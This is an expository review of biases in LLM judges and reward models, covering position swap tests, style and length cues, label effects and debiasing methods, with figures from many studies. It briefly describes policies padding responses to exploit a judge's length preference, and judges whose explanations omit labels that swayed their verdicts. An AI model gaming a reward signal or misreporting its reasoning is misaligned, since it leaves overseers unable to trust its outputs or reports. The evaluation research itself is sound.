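If style helps a judge on Easy and hurts it on Hard, reducing the weight it gives to style should lower its Easy score and raise its Hard score. This has happened in several attempts at debiasing. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing methods consistently lowered Easy scores and raised Hard scores. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), stronger debiasing likewise reduced accuracy on Easy. The paper uses a middle setting, which had a total score of 69.35.

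*Patterning in Practice* gives the most detailed figures. The researchers trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on a public preference dataset. They estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench. From these estimates they calculated weights that should make the model better on Hard and *worse* on Easy, then trained it again with those weights. A second version set separate targets for each split in each of five categories. The table gives averages over five training runs.

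| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The first version gained 14.2 points on Hard and lost 14.0 on Easy, so its average hardly changed. The second gained 10.2 on Hard and lost 5.6 on Easy. By the earlier formula, the style weight fell from 0.67 to 0.23 in the first version and to 0.43 in the second, while scores on Normal changed by 1.5 points or less. Most of the gain on Hard therefore came from relying less on style, and the two versions became little or no better at finding errors.

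Some of the loss on Easy doesn't reflect worse judgment of content. The original model got some Easy pairs right only because the correct response was more elaborate. If it kept its Normal score of 70.6% and stopped using style altogether, it would score 70.6% on all three splits. Its accuracy would fall by 17 points on Easy and rise by 28 on Hard, and its average would rise by nearly 4. A model that stops using style can therefore avoid a loss on Easy only if it also gets better at judging content.

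But the first version lost more on Easy than this explains. If the substance margin stays the same, cutting the style weight enough to raise Hard by 14.2 points should lower Easy by about 8.9 points, but Easy fell by 14.0. For the second version, the expected drop is about 6 points, close to the actual 5.6. The first version may have overshot because its target directly specified worse results on Easy, which is different from training the model to ignore style. The first version also collapsed on harmless safety prompts, which was hard to see from the average because it barely changed. The researchers traced the collapse to a small class of training pairs, confirmed the cause by experiment and used the finding to design the second version.

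The researchers used RM-Bench losses to choose the weights, so an improvement on RM-Bench mainly shows that the method can raise scores on the benchmark it was tuned on. Scores on RewardBench 2, which was not used for tuning, fell by 1.4 points in the first version and by 4.3 in the second, which had the better RM-Bench average. But weights from the 9B model also reduced the bias in the 2B and 27B versions of Gemma 2, and partly in Llama 3.1 8B, so they reflect something in the preference data that affects more than one model.

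*SteerRM* (2026) tries to remove the bias without retraining. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into more interpretable features, to find and suppress features linked to formatting. It tests this on six reward models based on Llama 3.1. *Patterning in Practice* reports that in the strongest main result, Hard rose by 10.3 points, Easy fell by 5.5 and Normal fell by 0.2. The second version of patterning, a very different method, made almost the same trade-off.

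Whether a judge should ignore length depends on how it will be used. *Patterning in Practice* reports that in several open preference datasets, the chosen response is the longer one 56% to 63% of the time. Some of that imbalance is annotator bias, but longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more of what the user needs. A judge that gives length a small positive weight could therefore be right slightly more often on ordinary requests than one that ignores it. That weight becomes a problem when a policy is trained against the judge, because the policy can add length and formatting without adding anything useful.

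In a third approach, *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to list how two responses differ, mark each difference as material or immaterial, and write criteria from the material ones. The 8-billion-parameter version averages 76.1 on RM-Bench, with 73.1 in Chat, 75.9 in Math, 63.2 in Code and 92.4 in Safety. The paper lists GPT-4o at 72.5. The judge beats Skywork in every domain except Safety, but the main comparison doesn't give separate scores for Easy, Normal and Hard, so an average of 76 could come from 76 on all three or from 98, 80 and 50.

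## Separating order effects from consistent errors

An LLM judge that compares two responses can be influenced by their order as well as their style. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor the first response or the second because of its position. The usual check is the swap test, which runs the judge on each pair in both orders. It only catches errors that depend on the order, so a judge that picks the same polished wrong answer both times passes.

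### Three outcomes for each pair

If the judge has to pick a winner, each pair can go one of three ways. Let $c$ be the share of pairs it gets right in both orders, $w$ the share it gets wrong in both (its consistent errors), and $f$ the share on which its choice changes. On a changed pair, exactly one of the two verdicts is right, so

$$\text{average accuracy} = c + \frac{f}{2}, \qquad \text{positional agreement} = c + w = 1 - f$$

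Writing $A$ for average accuracy and $G$ for positional agreement, these give

$$f = 1 - G, \qquad c = A - \frac{1-G}{2}, \qquad w = \frac{1+G}{2} - A$$

A judge that guesses at random each time would have $c = 25\%$, $w = 25\%$ and $f = 50\%$.

The formulas apply directly to LLMBar because Zeng and colleagues report average accuracy and positional agreement for each subset. On Neighbor, where the worse response answers a similar but different instruction, GPT-4 with the plain prompt had 64.2% accuracy and 89.6% agreement. That gives $f = 10.4\%$, $c = 59.0\%$ and $w = 30.6\%$. The table lists the results for every subset as numbers of pairs.

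| Subset | Pairs | Right in both orders | Wrong in both | Changed | Average accuracy | Credit only if right in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | 92 | 5 | 3 | 93.5% | 92.0% |
| Neighbor | 134 | 79 | 41 | 14 | 64.2% | 59.0% |
| GPTInst | 92 | 66 | 17 | 9 | 76.6% | 71.7% |
| GPTOut | 47 | 33 | 8 | 6 | 76.6% | 70.2% |
| Manual | 46 | 32 | 9 | 5 | 75.0% | 69.6% |

GPT-4 gave 96 wrong verdicts on Neighbor, counting both orders. Of these, 82 came from the 41 pairs it got wrong in both orders, and 14 from pairs where its verdict changed with the order. It was consistently wrong on 30.6% of pairs, more than the 25% expected from random guessing, even though its accuracy is well above chance.

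Discarding verdicts that change when the responses are swapped hardly improves accuracy on Neighbor. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 120 pairs and was right on 79 of them, or 65.8%, compared with 64.2% without the filter. On Natural, 94.8% of the consistent verdicts were right, so how much a tester can trust a consistent verdict depends heavily on the category.

### What swapping can repair

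Settling every changed pair correctly would raise GPT-4's accuracy on Neighbor to $c + f$, or 69.4%, but the 41 consistent errors would remain. Other changes to the prompt raised accuracy well above that, as these results for GPT-4 on the same 134 pairs show. All but the first prompt include the rules telling the judge to put instruction following first.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Agreement | Right in both | Wrong in both | Changed |
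|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.2% | 89.6% | 79 | 41 | 14 |
| Rules | 78.7% | 93.3% | 101 | 24 | 9 |
| Rules, reasoning in both orders, then reconciling | 78.7% | 99.3% | 105 | 28 | 1 |
| Rules, several GPT-4 judges in discussion | 82.5% | 85.8% | 101 | 14 | 19 |
| Rules, metrics and reference | 85.4% | 94.8% | 111 | 16 | 7 |

Adding the rules removed 17 consistent errors. When GPT-4 also judged both orders and reconciled its verdicts, the number of pairs whose verdict changed with the order fell from nine to one, but accuracy stayed at 78.7%. Four more pairs were judged correctly in both orders, and four more were judged incorrectly in both. The discussion method had the lowest agreement in the table but was more accurate than either of the two prompts above it. A tester who chose a prompt by its agreement would have picked the reconciling one, which made twice as many consistent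 errors as the discussion method.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trains linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on a judge's internal activations as it reads a pair in one order. The probes predict whether the verdict will change after a swap, and for all four judges tested they beat a baseline that doesn't use activations. Using them could avoid running many pairs a second time, but even a perfect probe would miss all 41 of GPT-4's consistent errors on Neighbor, because those verdicts don't change after a swap.

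### How the scoring rule moves the result

A benchmark can show each pair in one random order, average over both orders, or give credit only when the judge is right in both. The first two have the same expected value, $c + f/2$, but using a single random order adds noise because each pair whose verdict changes with the order is scored right or wrong at random. For GPT-4 on Neighbor, this noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Requiring the judge to be right in both orders gives $c$, which is lower by $f/2$, or 1.5 points on Natural and 5.2 on Neighbor.

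Presenting every pair in a fixed order is riskier than randomizing the order. RewardBench's data lists the better response first in every pair, so a tester who kept that order would inflate the score of any judge that favors the first position. With a fixed order, GPT-4's score on Neighbor could be anywhere from 59.0% to 69.4%, depending on how many of the 14 verdicts that changed with the order came out right. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) randomized the order of each RewardBench pair to avoid this problem. Their study covers 21 judges, including several released in early 2026.

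The choice of rule matters far more when a judge is very sensitive to order. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini had an accuracy of 67.6% on JudgeBench, and its verdict changed with the order on 38.0% of pairs. This gives $c \approx 48.6\%$ and $w \approx 13.4\%$, so requiring both verdicts to be right would lower its accuracy by 19 points. The split is approximate because the two inputs come from separate runs, but Tan and colleagues had earlier found a similar score of 50.0% for GPT-4o-mini, using a different prompt and a rule that gives no credit for contradictory verdicts. Falcon-180B has a positional agreement of 12%, so the both-orders rule would cap its score at 12% rather than 56%.

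A common fix for position bias is to run both orders and declare a tie when the verdicts conflict. Soumik (2026) compared ways to debias judges in *Judging the Judges* and found that this fix raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench by 4.7 points, though the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. MT-Bench's human labels include ties, so a tie can be the right answer there. LLMBar's labels do not, so Soumik's scoring counts every tie as an error. For a judge that otherwise always picks a winner, the fix therefore lowers the LLMBar score from $c + f/2$ to $c$, where $c$ is the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders and $f$ is the share where the verdict changes with the order. The judge may still be more useful with the fix, because the ties show which verdicts depend on order.

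### Changed verdicts and a lean to one side

A high flip rate $f$ after a swap doesn't show which position the judge favors, or whether it favors one. Let $f_1$ be the share of pairs on which the judge picks whichever response is shown first in both orders, and $f_2$ the share on which it picks whichever is shown second. Without ties, $f = f_1 + f_2$, and the judge picks the first response in a share $0.5 + (f_1 - f_2)/2$ of all its verdicts. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both 20%, the judge favors neither position overall, but its choice depends on the order for 40% of pairs.

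Norman and colleagues measure a judge's lean toward one position as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts for the first response. On MT-Bench, it ranges from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. These figures probably include something besides position bias. Without ties, the lean can't exceed half the flip rate, but Llama 3.3 70B has a reported lean of 0.057 and a flip rate of 0.077. Ties would explain the mismatch, because they lower the first response's share of wins even if the judge treats both positions alike. Differences between the runs that produced the two figures would also explain it.

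The favored position also changes with the judge and the task. Most of the 2023 judges that Zheng and colleagues tested favored the first response. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports the reverse on SummEval, a dataset of summaries. When shown each pair in both orders, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second 794 times and whichever came first once. GPT-4o-mini also favored the second, by 273 to 27. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A tester therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one kind of task and use it to correct results on another.

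Some verdicts change for reasons unrelated to order, because a judge can give different answers to an identical prompt. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as Soumik's, tested for this by giving 15 judges the same prompts three times at a temperature of 1, which allows random variation. The strongest judges gave their most common answer over 95% of the time but kept the same winner after a swap on only 76% to 89% of pairs, so most of their changes after a swap were order effects.

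Stability on repeated prompts is not evidence against position bias, since a judge that always picks the first response gives the same verdict every time. Norman and colleagues give the example of Qwen 3 8B, which had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 but the largest position bias of all 21 judges.

### Where order matters most

#### Close pairs

Let $m$ be how strongly the content of the two responses moves the judge towards the correct one, with a negative value if it moves the judge towards the incorrect one. Let $b$ be the advantage of being shown first. The judge is right if $m + b > 0$ when the correct response comes first, and if $m - b > 0$ when it comes second. Its verdict therefore changes with the order only when $m$ lies between $-|b|$ and $|b|$. If $m$ is below $-|b|$, the judge is wrong in both orders.

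In this simple model, order matters when the judge has only a weak preference between the responses, which can happen even when one is clearly better. Experts found LLMBar's adversarial pairs clear, but swapping the order changed GPT-4's verdict on 10.4% of those in the Neighbor subset, compared with only 3% of Natural pairs. Its many consistent errors suggest that it often strongly preferred the wrong response.

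Shi and colleagues ran the largest study of quality gaps, comparing answers from about 40 models with a fixed baseline answer to each question on MT-Bench and DevBench, a software development benchmark. Judges were more consistent when a model was much better or much worse than the baseline, and prompt length made little difference.

Part of that relationship is built into the measure. Shi and colleagues calculate a model's win rate from the judges' own verdicts, counting a changed verdict as half a win. They define the quality gap as the distance of that win rate from 50%. If a judge's verdict changes on half of a model's pairs, the gap can't exceed 25 points, however good the model is. So inconsistency makes the gap look small, and a small gap also makes verdicts less consistent.

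A measure of quality that doesn't use the judge's verdicts would avoid this. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) had a judge compare pairs of scientific papers on 20 hypotheses, such as whether a paper fails to justify its novelty. Its verdicts were more consistent when the papers' review scores were further apart, but the effect was weak. The researchers had chosen pairs with large differences in quality, so their data couldn't show much about close pairs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), verdicts changed most often on near ties even when the responses stayed in the same order, so some of the extra changes on close pairs are probably ordinary noise. Closeness seems to matter, but these studies don't show how much.

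Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible, at 0.04 or less for five judges. That test used pairs of identical responses and let the judge declare a tie, but ties between identical responses are very easy to recognize. Zheng and colleagues found that even 2023 judges always declared a tie for identical answers, while the same generation had severe position bias on answers that were only similar.

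#### Hard categories

Norman and colleagues compared order effects on MT-Bench and the harder JudgeBench for 16 of their judges. The median flip rate after swapping the order of the answers was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench.

| Judge | MT-Bench flip rate | JudgeBench flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 22.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, flipped less often on JudgeBench, at only 0.58 times their MT-Bench rates. Both judges were right on about 96% of JudgeBench pairs, so those pairs weren't hard for them, while many MT-Bench pairs have no clear winner. Norman and colleagues turned off the reasoning mode of several judges, including Gemini, so their results may not hold when these models are run normally.

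Order effects may account for a larger share of a judge's errors on hard pairs than on deceptive ones. On JudgeBench, where the wrong answers weren't designed to be attractive, about 59% of GPT-4o-mini's wrong verdicts came from pairs on which its verdict changed when the answers were swapped. For GPT-4 on Neighbor, the figure was 15%. This isn't a clean comparison because the judges differ as well as the pairs, but it is what one would expect if a judge that can't find the error chooses by position, while a misleading answer leads it to the same wrong choice in either order.

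Shi and colleagues also found that a judge's consistency can differ greatly between tasks. Claude 3 Haiku picked the same winner in both orders on 57% of MT-Bench pairs but only 23% of DevBench pairs, where it strongly favored the second response. GPT-4's figures were 82% and 83%. They allowed ties on DevBench but not on MT-Bench, which may account for some of Haiku's drop.

#### Weak judges

Small models tend to do worst on the swap test. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs in a sample of 1,120 for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Random guessing would give 50%, or 67% if ties were an equally likely third verdict. Llama 3 8B exceeded both rates, so its verdicts must have depended on position.

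Newer and larger models aren't always better. On Norman and colleagues' measure of lean, GPT-5.4 (0.083) and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.094) did worse than GPT-4o (0.045), which is two years older than GPT-5.4. The researchers had predicted that both newer models would score below 0.05.

### An audit of judge upgrades

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) studies how scores change when a tester replaces the judge but keeps the same responses. The judges were four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. The data were all 419 LLMBar pairs, 894 pairs from PandaLM's test set, 1,997 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, and 200 answers to technical support questions that the judges graded on a three-level scale.

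The largest Qwen3 model was more accurate than the smallest on LLMBar (67.8% vs. 46.3%) and Chatbot Arena (68.8% vs. 62.5%), but slightly less accurate on PandaLM (76.9% vs. 77.9%) and less accurate on the graded answers (53.0% vs. 59.5%). Yang and colleagues tested each step from one model to the next on the three pairwise datasets, 18 tests in all. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant difference only for the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on both LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. None of the MiniMax releases was reliably better than the one before, and no judge was best on every dataset.

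#### Flip rates and accuracy

On LLMBar, swapping the order of the two responses changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen3's verdicts, compared with 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax models. Adding harmless padding to a response also swayed the MiniMax models much less. Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to change a smaller share of their verdicts after a swap (correlation −0.957).

That correlation is very strong, but it comes from one dataset and two model families, so there are fewer than eight independent observations. Accuracy also limits the flip rate. Since average accuracy is $c + f/2$, the flip rate can't exceed twice the error rate, so a judge that is right 90% of the time can change its verdict on at most 20% of pairs. But a low flip rate doesn't guarantee high accuracy. SteamSHP, for example, rarely changed its verdict on Neighbor but was wrong in both orders on 99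 of the 134 pairs.

Even the smallest Qwen3 makes more consistent errors than order-dependent ones. If its 46.3% accuracy is close to its average over both orders, it was right in both orders on about 30% of LLMBar pairs, wrong in both on 38%, and inconsistent on 32%. Consistent errors would then account for about 70% of its wrong verdicts.

#### Why five votes barely help

Another common remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask it several times and take the majority verdict. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its votes are independent, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. Yang and colleagues tried this by sampling each judge repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7. For the smallest Qwen3 on LLMBar, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a gain of about eight pairs out of 419.

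Even with five independent votes, majority voting would have lowered this judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 43.1%, because voting amplifies the more common outcome and this judge was wrong more often than right. The observed scores hardly moved because the judge kept repeating the same verdicts.

Yang and colleagues measure this with the error correlation $\rho$, which is 0 for independent votes and 1 if the judge is always right or always wrong on a given pair. Their model gives each pair its own probability $q$ that a vote is correct, drawn from a beta distribution:

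$$q \sim \text{Beta}(ps,\ (1-p)s), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

Here $p$ is the judge's overall accuracy. Given a pair's $q$, the votes on that pair are independent. When $\rho$ is near 1, $q$ is near 0 or 1 for almost every pair. Additional votes then nearly always match the first, and on pairs where $q$ is below one half they make a wrong verdict more likely.

The estimated $\rho$ on LLMBar was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax. With $\rho = 0.68$, five votes from a judge that is right 70% of the time would reach only 70.7% accuracy, and with $\rho = 0.95$ they would stay at 70.0%. The statistical model's median error in predicting the accuracy of real juries on LLMBar was 0.8 points, compared with 7.8 for a prediction that assumes the votes are independent.

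Juries of different models also performed worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Yang and colleagues conclude that mixing model families doesn't by itself make errors independent when all the judges get the same prompt. This is a particular problem for adversarial subsets, whose designers look for wrong answers that many judges will prefer.

#### Debate and missing logs

The largest gains came from debates, in which two judges exchanged arguments for up to three rounds. Pairing the smallest Qwen3 model with GLM-5.1, a much stronger judge, raised accuracy on LLMBar by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. Pairing Qwen3 4B with GLM-5.1 raised it by 24.3 points, to 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% on its own, so the debate with Qwen3 4B was no more accurate than the stronger judge alone.

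Some of the gain may also be an artifact of how the software handled unreadable verdicts. In the first round, it recorded them as votes for response A, and the researchers didn't log how often this happened. Frequent failures would make a judge look biased towards one position and lower its first-round accuracy, and the recovery would then be wrongly attributed to the debate. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the debate results as only suggestive. The same kind of default could produce apparent position bias in an ordinary swap test, so testers should count unreadable verdicts separately before attributing the bias to the judge.

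## Testing one surface cue at a time

The swap test changes only the order of the responses. A tester can check any other surface cue the same way, by changing it without altering the substance of either response and counting how many verdicts change.

### From an original pair to a changed verdict

Suppose a user asks whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. One response says "0.9 is greater than 0.11," the other says "0.11 is greater than 0.9," and the judge picks the correct one. The tester then adds "Undoubtedly" to the start of the wrong response. If the judge now picks that response, the added word caused the change, because nothing else in the prompt is different. If the judge's verdicts vary on identical prompts, the tester has to run both versions several times and compare the results.

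Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, write the condition that an unbiased judge should meet as

$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X)$$

where $r$ is the verdict, $X$ is the content of the texts and $C$ is the cue. They show a judge the same two summaries with no labels, with true labels, with the labels exchanged, and with a placebo, which is a credible-looking badge that carries no information. The placebo is a useful control because a judge might react to the presence of a label, whatever the label says.

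Accuracy on an adversarial subset such as LLMBar's Neighbor can't isolate a cause this way, because the two responses in each pair differ in many respects. A flip rate doesn't measure accuracy, and it is likely to be higher on close pairs, as with the swap test.

### Twelve cues in JudgeBiasBench

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges and reward models on 12 cues. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts with 500 pairs per cue from HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of human preferences. They inject the cues in four ways:

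- For seven cues, including length and formatting, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites both responses. It adds the cue to the worse response and weakens or removes it in the better one.
- For gender and race, a sentence such as "I am a woman" goes in front of the better response.
- For two cues, the responses stay the same but the text around them changes. One version claims that most people prefer the worse response. The other puts "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" between the two responses, so that the worse one looks like a correction.
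- For position, the worse response moves from second place to first.

A rewrite can accidentally make the worse response better. Zhou and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the pairs with rewritten or prefixed responses, and kept only those on which it still agreed with the human label. This left between 291 and 397 pairs per cue. The filter also removes pairs on which the cue fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the remaining pairs probably understate the bias. Two PhD students checked 100 of the rewritten pairs. They found the intended cue in 95 and thought the better response was still better in 97.

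The benchmark's score is the bias sensitivity rate (BSR), the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{pairs right before the edit and wrong after it}}{\text{pairs right before the edit}}$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, picked the better response in 267 of the 304 original formatting pairs. After the edit, it switched to the worse response in 59 of those 267, for a BSR of 22.1%. The BSR excludes pairs that the judge got wrong before the edit, which is meant to separate bias from an inability to tell which response is better.

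The table compares three judges with nearly the same accuracy on the original pairs ("Acc."). Both columns are percentages. The last three cues don't apply to reward models, which score one response at a time.

| Bias | Cue | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: acc. | BSR | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B: acc. | BSR | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2: acc. | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Extra words | 88.7 | 11.2 | 84.2 | 15.5 | 84.5 | 38.2 |
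| Authority | Citations or references | 84.5 | 3.1 | 79.7 | 3.6 | 79.2 | 6.3 |
| Beauty | Attractive formatting | 87.8 | 22.1 | 82.2 | 20.4 | 82.2 | 35.2 |
| Assertiveness | Confident wording | 87.2 | 5.9 | 86.0 | 6.3 | 84.1 | 20.7 |
| Sycophancy | Agreement or flattery | 88.5 | 8.1 | 84.4 | 13.7 | 85.8 | 19.8 |
| Sentiment | Emotional tone | 82.9 | 5.5 | 80.1 | 4.7 | 79.1 | 8.6 |
| Concreteness | Numbers and technical terms | 79.3 | 1.7 | 80.1 | 7.9 | 82.0 | 18.9 |
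| Gender | Identity sentence | 94.8 | 10.3 | 84.4 | 15.2 | 86.5 | 32.5 |
| Race | Identity sentence | 90.2 | 12.7 | 87.9 | 21.1 | 86.5 | 39.3 |
| Bandwagon | Claimed majority view | 74.0 | 19.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Superficial reflection | "Wait" phrase | 80.4 | 11.9 | – | – | – | – |
| Position | Worse response first | 79.6 | 9.6 | – | – | – | – |
| Overall | | 83.9 | 10.2 | 83.0 | 11.4 | 83.1 | 23.3 |

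The two reward models differ by 0.1 points in accuracy, but one has twice the BSR of the other. A tester who looked only at accuracy on ordinary pairs would have no reason to choose between them.

Formatting and claims about what most people prefer still changed many of the accurate judges' verdicts. The effect of length varied more from judge to judge. o4-mini was right on 83.8% of the original pairs, about the same as Claude, but its BSR for length was 30.5%. Citations and emotional tone had little effect on the accurate judges. Some models fine-tuned for judging did much worse. Auto-J-13B, for instance, had a BSR of 73.8% for length and 75.1% for concreteness.

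Zhou and colleagues conclude that reward models are particularly vulnerable to gender and race bias, but their test can't establish this. "I am a woman" is an odd way to begin an answer to most questions, and a judge might mark the answer down for irrelevance. They would need to rule this out with a control sentence, such as "I am left-handed" or the same sentence with a different identity.

#### Changes in the other direction

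BSR also leaves out verdicts that change from wrong to right. Across all the cues, the Skywork model changed 288 verdicts from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right. Its accuracy therefore fell only from 83.0% to 81.5%, a drop that was not clearly distinguishable from chance in Zhou and colleagues' test ($p = 0.056$). The Llama reward model changed 588 verdicts from right to wrong and 161 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 68.9%. The two models differ much more in lost accuracy than in BSR.

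An attractive cue on the worse response can't turn a wrong verdict into a right one. Such corrections may have occurred because some judges dislike certain cues, or because the rewriting changed more than the cue. The filter probably contributed too, since it kept pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro could clearly identify the better response after the edit.

JudgeBiasBench never adds an attractive cue to the better response, and this omission matters most when developers train a judge to resist cues. Zhou and colleagues trained a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B on extra examples in which rejected responses carried the cues. Its BSR was 12.2%, compared with 33.3% for a version with ordinary training. However, it was right on 80.5% of the pairs with cues and only 75.5% of the original pairs. A judge that had learned to ignore cues would probably not do better when they are present. The filter may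 explain some of the difference, but the model may also have learned to treat the cues as signs of a bad response. Separating these explanations would require pairs in which the better response carries the cue.

### Labels for source, date and identity

Rewriting a response always risks changing its substance. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, avoided this by attaching false labels to unchanged responses. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations of mostly factual topics, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. Below each pair they added one sentence about each response, for instance that the first was written in 2025 and the second in 1950. They then swapped the labels and ran the judge again, keeping the responses in the same order.

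They define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are exchanged. The figures they publish, however, are a difference between two selection rates:

$$\text{VSR} = P(\text{picks first} \mid \text{labels } a, b) - P(\text{picks first} \mid \text{labels } b, a)$$

On ELI5, GPT-4o picked the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, and in 42 when the labels were swapped. This 30-point shift toward the newer date means that at least 30 verdicts changed. As many as 86 could have changed, because changes toward the older date cancel changes toward the newer one. The published rate therefore measures a judge's net lean toward a label, and the flip rate may be much higher.

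Labels giving a response's source also affected the judgments. On ELI5, GPT-4o favored "expert" over "unknown" by 18 points and "human" over "unknown" by 7. On the stories, GPT-4o favored "human" over "LLM" by 16 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 22.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives the shifts on LitBench, in points, toward the newer date, the human author and the educated author. The last two columns give the share of explanations that mention the education label.

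| Judge | Date | Source | Education | Mentions education, LitBench | Mentions education, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 | 6.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 | 13.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 | 5.5% | 7.0% |

Gender labels moved the results by no more than about 6 points, in no consistent direction. Ethnicity labels also had small, inconsistent effects. Marioriyad and colleagues describe the judges as effectively insensitive to gender labels, but their figures support only the narrower claim that the judges had no consistent net preference for any gender label.

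#### Factual answers and stories

Across all labels and judges, the average size of the shift was about 23 points on the stories and 18 on the factual answers. Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on labels when the criteria are open-ended. The results for the source labels fit this explanation. GPT-4o's lean toward human authors rose from 6 points on ELI5 to 16 on LitBench, and Qwen's rose from 7 to 25.

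The date labels don't fit this pattern, although the paper lists them among the cues that do. Five of the six judges leaned further toward the newer date on factual answers (ELI5) than on stories (LitBench). For Gemma and Qwen the gap was only a few points, which could be chance with 100 pairs, but Llama's shift was 37 points on ELI5 and 14 on LitBench. One possible reason is that a scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, which isn't a problem for a story.

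#### What the explanations mention

Both studies asked the judge for a short explanation with each verdict and counted how often it mentioned the label. In *The Silent Judge*, no explanation did. Leaving out the label is a problem only if the label influenced the verdict. GPT-4o changed at least 30 of its 100 ELI5 verdicts when the dates were exchanged, but none of its explanations mentioned a date.

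The six judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* varied more than the title implies. On ELI5, Gemma mentioned the dates in 46% of its explanations and Qwen in 57%, while the other four never mentioned them. On average, judges mentioned labels in about 10% of explanations for factual answers and 2% for stories.

A mention of the label is also poor evidence that the label affected the judgment. Ethnicity came up in 46% of Qwen's ELI5 explanations, yet the model's net shift was only 3 points. Explanations are therefore unreliable evidence of which cues affect a judge, whether or not they mention the cue.

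### Formatting and length in five judges

Soumik's study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* used pairs that an unbiased judge should call a tie. The five judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The study tested four biases (style, length, position and preference for a particular model's answers) on 375 controlled pairs, and nine ways of reducing bias on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar.

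For each bias, the score is the share of verdicts for the response with the cue minus the share for the response without it. It runs from −1 to 1, and a judge that always declares a tie scores 0. The style pairs compare Markdown formatting with plain prose that has the same content. In the length pairs, one response is an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, that is supposed to add no new facts.

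| Judge | Style (toward Markdown) | Length (toward longer) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Soumik calls style the dominant bias, but the figure for position bias, at most 0.04, comes from the easier test with identical responses. The style scores are still large, and position can't have produced them because they are averaged over both presentation orders.

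Llama and Claude showed length biases in opposite directions, but there were only 50 length pairs. Llama clearly preferred length, favoring the longer response in 22 more pairs than the shorter one. Claude favored the shorter response in only six more pairs than the longer one, so its preference for brevity is far less certain.

#### Which remedies worked

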